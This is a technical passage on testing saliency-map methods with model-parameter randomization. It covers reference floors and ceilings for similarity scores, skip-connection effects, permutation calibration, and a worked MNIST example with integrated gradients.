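The similarity between two random networks also helps in judging how much of the trained map comes from the image and the architecture. Let $C$ be the pattern that these put into every map. Suppose that each random network's map has a correlation of $a$ with $C$, that the trained map has a correlation of $b$ with $C$, and that the maps are otherwise unrelated. Then

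$$\rho_{\text{random, random}} = a^2,\qquad \rho_{\text{trained, random}} = ab,\qquad b = \frac{\rho_{\text{trained, random}}}{\sqrt{\rho_{\text{random, random}}}} .$$

If two random networks' maps correlate at 0.25, then $a = 0.5$, and even a trained map that consisted only of $C$ would score just 0.5 against a randomized one. A reader who didn't know the 0.25 figure would probably interpret a score of 0.5 as a moderate change. The formula assumes that the sign of the correlation isn't arbitrary, so it suits absolute maps better than signed ones.

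The label test needs its own reference, the similarity between the maps of two networks trained on the correct labels from different starting weights. Woerl and colleagues found that gradient maps differ considerably between such networks. If their maps correlate at 0.3, a correlation of 0.3 between the maps of a network trained on correct labels and one trained on shuffled labels is no evidence that the labels affect the maps.

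An edge detector gives a reference that involves no network. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps for Inception v3 and found that the maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants resembled it most. They also blanked out everything in a photograph except its edges and computed the maps again, and the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked much like the old ones. Resemblance to an edge detector is suspicious if the randomized map resembles it just as much, but it isn't a fault in itself, since a network may well recognize a bird by its outline.

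To measure the ceiling, the tester adds slight noise to the image, recomputes the map on the same trained network, and compares it with the original map. If their similarity is only 0.3, a score of 0.25 after randomization means little has changed, but if it is 0.9, the same score means a large change. The tester also has to measure this for the randomized network, because noise in either network's map lowers the similarity between the two.

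A ceiling means little unless the paper states the noise level, because the amount of noise matters a great deal. Kokhlikyan and colleagues shifted pixel values by up to 0.02, five times per image, and recorded the largest change in the integrated gradients map on an Inception network. Over ten images, this change averaged 0.289 for the trained network and peaked at 0.453 during the cascade. If these numbers are fractions of the map's length, as the Captum library computes them, the cosine similarity between the original and disturbed maps was about $1 - 0.289^2/2 = 0.96$ for the trained network and 0.90 at the peak. Integrated gradients is therefore quite stable under very small disturbances. Hedström and colleagues got a rise in SSIM by averaging over noisy copies, which suggests that their maps were much less stable.

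### Similarity that a correct map should keep

These floors don't apply halfway through a cascading randomization, when the lower layers still have their trained weights. Binder and colleagues give three reasons why even a faithful map should stay somewhat similar to the original at that stage.

The output of the lower layers may not depend on every part of the image. The network can be written as $g(\phi(x), \theta_R)$, where $\phi$ is the part that keeps its trained weights and $\theta_R$ are the random weights above it. If $\phi$ doesn't depend on a pixel, the network's output doesn't either, whatever the weights above $\phi$ are, so a faithful method must give that pixel a score of zero before and after randomization. By the formula for shared zeros, if $\phi$ doesn't depend on a quarter of the pixels, two otherwise unrelated absolute maps have a rank correlation of 0.57.

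Binder and colleagues illustrated this on VGG-16. They kept the layers up to layer 12, randomized the rest with five different seeds, and explained the output with layer-wise relevance propagation. Faces, hats, the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick stood out both before and after randomization, while a lake surface and grass did not. Explaining the activations of layer 12 directly gave similar results. However, the strict argument covers only pixels that $\phi$ ignores completely, and a real network probably responds a little to the lake.

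Skip connections are the second reason. In a residual network such as ResNet, each block adds its result to a copy of its input, and the copy bypasses the block's weights. Binder and colleagues approximate such a network as

$$\hat f(x;\theta_R) = A(x;\theta_R) + B(x),$$

where randomization changes only $A$. They randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34 and found that the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original ones. The part of the map that passed through the skip connection hardly changed, and it dominated the whole map. Suppose $B$ accounts for 80% of the variance of both maps and everything else in them is unrelated. Correct maps then correlate at 0.8, and a method could score lower only by leaving out something true or by adding noise.

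Large activations also tend to stay important. Suppose a unit receives $n_L$ large activations, each at least $K$ times as large as any of its $n_S$ small ones, and its new weights are normally distributed around zero. If the total contribution of the large activations is positive, then the probability that the small ones contribute at least as much is no more than

$$\frac12 - \frac1\pi \arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right).$$

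For $K=5$ and groups of equal size, this probability is 6%. If there are four times as many small activations as large ones, it is 12%. Binder and colleagues estimated such probabilities from the activations of three trained networks on 1,000 photographs and found them to be low. The theorem covers only a single unit, so it doesn't give the expected similarity of two whole maps. The new weights also have random signs, so the maps mainly preserve which regions matter, and absolute maps keep more of their similarity than signed ones.

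Binder and colleagues suggest comparing only the pixels to which the trained layers respond, and removing from the map whatever passes through skip connections. They concede that these refinements are hard to define formally or must be worked out separately for each architecture. Randomizing every layer is simpler and leaves no trained layer that responds to only some pixels or produces large activations, although a skip connection still copies its input.

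### Random networks as controls in a weather model

The October 2026 study *GNN-VIEW* shows what a test with controls looks like in practice. For each forecast of one variable at one place, it applies integrated gradients to about 4.8 million input numbers. It then randomizes all the weights at once, with five seeds, and compares maps in four pairings:

- the trained model's map with each randomized model's map
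- the randomized models' maps with one another
- the trained model's map with the input
- the randomized models' maps with the input

It compares maps by Pearson correlation rather than Spearman correlation, which shared near-zero scores would inflate. It also ranks the input fields, such as temperature at one altitude, by their share of the attribution and compares the rankings by Kendall correlation, which depends on how often two rankings put a pair of fields in the same order.

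For forecasts during Hurricane Laura in 2020, the trained model's map always correlated less with the randomized models' maps than those maps did with each other. The maps had almost no spatial correlation with the input, though the ranking of the fields partly followed the size of the inputs. The results were similar for 50 random forecasts and for 50 with the largest errors. For these two sets, *GNN-VIEW* uses a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the differences between two similarity scores for each forecast tend to be positive or negative, and it corrects the p-values for the number of tests.

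Pairing helps because some forecasts give similar maps whatever the model, and taking differences within a forecast removes that variation. However, all 50 forecasts use the same five randomized models, so the p-value reflects how the result varies between forecasts, but not how it would vary with five other sets of random weights.

A skip connection may also explain part of the result. The weather model copies the target's own field from six hours earlier to the output. A randomized model still does this, so its maps should contain that copy, always with the same sign. If the copy makes up most of a randomized model's map and less of the trained model's, the randomized maps will resemble one another more than they resemble the trained one. The maps would then be correct, and the gap would reflect a real difference between the models. *GNN-VIEW* also removes input fields in order of importance.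 Removing them in the order given by integrated gradients changed the forecasts more than removing them in order of input size.

### Calibrating against shuffled data

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, address the same problem in measuring how similarly two networks represent a set of inputs. They show that some popular measures rise with the width of the networks even when the representations are unrelated. Searching all pairs of layers and reporting the best match inflates the score further.

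Their remedy is to shuffle which input belongs to which representation, $K$ times, and recompute the score each time. They sort the $K$ shuffled scores together with the observed one and take the value at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(K+1)\rceil$ as the threshold $\tau$. They use $K = 200$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. The p-value and the calibrated score are

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : s^{(k)} \ge s_{\text{obs}}\}}{K+1},\qquad s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right),$$

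where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th shuffled score, $s_{\text{obs}}$ the observed score and $s_{\max}$ the highest possible score. With a threshold of 0.4, an observed similarity of 0.7 becomes 0.5. The calibration changed a published conclusion. Under a common measure, the similarity between image and language models had a correlation of 0.86 with the capability of the language model, and this fell to 0.45 after calibration.

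The most useful rule for saliency maps is that the shuffled data must go through the whole analysis. If a tester takes absolute values, sums the colour channels, divides by the largest score and reports the highest of five correlations, then each reference score must also be the highest of five correlations between maps processed the same way. A floor computed for single signed maps would be too low.

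The shuffling is harder to apply to saliency maps. Gröger and colleagues assume that, if two representations are unrelated, every way of pairing up the inputs is equally likely. Pixels don't meet this condition, because neighbouring pixels have similar scores and both maps show the same image. Shuffling the pixels of a 299 by 299 map would give correlations with a standard deviation of only 0.003, so a rank correlation of 0.006 would count as significant. The random mask of 2018 has the same problem. Shuffling images, which pairs the trained map of one digit with the randomized map of another, keeps the black margin that all digits share but loses the shape of the digit.

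Shuffling networks works better. Suppose a tester has one trained network and 19 randomized ones, computes each network's map of the same image, and works out each map's average similarity to the other 19. If training made no difference to the maps, each of the 20 would be equally likely to have the lowest average, so if the trained network's map has the lowest, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. With five randomized networks the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, or 0.17, so five seeds can't give a significant result at the 0.05 level for a single image. A method that ignores the weights gives 20 identical maps and therefore no significant result, and a program that returns random numbers gets one only by chance. But a method whose maps are unrelated from one network to the next may also get no significant result, even if its map of the trained network is correct.

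### A task with a known answer

All of these references keep the images and the task fixed, but Yona and Greenfeld changed the task. They deleted the bottom half of about half the MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. For an intact digit, this network's Guided Backpropagation map clearly differed from a random network's, whereas the method's maps hardly differ between trained and random networks when the task is to recognize the digit.

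They also built pairs of small photographs, each with one image from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and one from another group that included baboon and payphone. The correct label was always the class of the image from the first group. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on these pairs reached an accuracy of about 0.77. Its gradient maps and Guided Backpropagation maps both highlighted the espresso and left out the other picture, while a random network's maps highlighted both pictures.

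So Guided Backpropagation passes on these tasks, although it failed under every measure on ordinary photographs. Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye and didn't compute similarity scores, so their result doesn't contradict the earlier numbers. A verdict therefore applies to a method on a particular task, and the earlier failures still count for someone who wants to explain an ordinary photo classifier.

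Paired images can also test the similarity measure. The correct map for the trained network covers only one of the two pictures, while a random network's map should favor neither, so the two maps should differ. A measure that scores them as highly similar can't detect a large change of location and shouldn't be used to reach a verdict.

### A procedure

Sarpong and Commey argue that attributions have meaning only relative to the assumptions behind them, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. Their framework covers choices within the attribution method, such as the baseline. A randomization test also requires choices about how to turn the method's output into a final score, which the steps below cover.

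1. State which property of the map is under test. For location, compare absolute maps. For the sign, compare signed maps and take the absolute value of the correlation for each random network before averaging, because symmetric output weights bring the plain average to zero. For size, compare the unscaled scores, and draw the new weights at the same scale as the trained ones.

2. Before computing any result, fix the way of combining colour channels, the scaling, the similarity measure and its settings (including $L$ for SSIM), the class to explain, and the treatment of constant maps.

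3. Compute a floor and a ceiling with exactly the same steps. If they are close together, the measure can't distinguish a complete change from no change, and the tester should choose another measure before looking at the method's own score.

4. Randomize the whole network many times. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 between random networks and 0.2 between images. One random network and 1,000 images give an average with a standard error of 0.10. Ten random networks with 100 different images each require the same number of randomized maps and give 0.03.

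5. Report the average, the spread over networks, and an interval that reflects the variation between networks as well as between images, next to the floor and the ceiling.

6. Conclude only that the map depends on the weights or that it doesn't. It depends on them if the interval lies clearly below the ceiling. As Binder and colleagues argue, the test should not rank the methods that pass it, so a score near the floor is no better than one halfway up.

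The floor shows how much of the remaining similarity the image and the architecture can account for, which helps users interpret the saliency maps. It does not affect the yes-or-no answer in the last step.

### Integrated gradients on a handwritten digit

The published MNIST figures are enough to try out most of the procedure. A typical digit has about 157 stroke pixels out of 784, so about 80% of its pixels are black. The Spearman correlation of absolute maps measures location. The table's all-pixel values come from applying the formula for shared zeros to the stroke-pixel values, with 80% of the pixels black.

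| Pixels compared | Floor: digit times random vectors | Integrated gradients, output layer randomized | Ceiling: identical maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.991 | 0.990 | 1 |
| Stroke pixels only | 0.424 | About 0.4 | 1 |

In both rows, integrated gradients scores within about 0.02 of the digit multiplied by random noise, which is the score to expect if randomization replaced everything the network contributes to the map. The score of nearly 1.0 in the workshop paper is consistent with a complete change in that contribution.

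Over all pixels, however, the floor and the ceiling are only 0.009 apart, so step 3 should have ruled this measure out. On the stroke pixels they are 0.58 apart, and integrated gradients is at the floor. The answer to the location question is yes, because the ranking of the stroke pixels depends on the weights.

Two things could weaken this answer. The ceiling of 1 assumes a perfectly stable map, and Sundararajan and Taly didn't measure how stable their maps were. However, the verdict would change only if a map were so noisy that its similarity to its own recomputed version was about 0.4. They also averaged over 50 images without saying how many times they redrew the weights, so their average of 0.4 has no interval that covers the variation between random networks.

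If the tester measures the ceiling by adding noise to the whole image, the black pixels no longer equal the baseline, and they get small random scores instead of zeros. Even if the stroke pixels keep their order and stay above all the others, the absolute correlation with the original map is then $\sqrt{1-0.8^3} = 0.70$, which puts the ceiling below the floor of 0.99. Adding the noise only to the stroke pixels avoids this.

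The published average correlation of 0.0 doesn't show whether the pattern of signs changes, because symmetric output weights produce that average in any case. The average absolute correlation would be more informative. Its floor is about 0.07 if the signs of the 157 stroke pixels vary independently. Neighbouring pixels in real maps often share a sign, which raises the floor, so the tester should measure it on pairs of random networks. In the coloured pictures, parts of an 8 flip sign while others don't, which suggests that the pattern does change.

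The falling sum of the scores is weak evidence about size because the new weights were so small. A fair comparison would require repeating the test with weights drawn at the trained scale.
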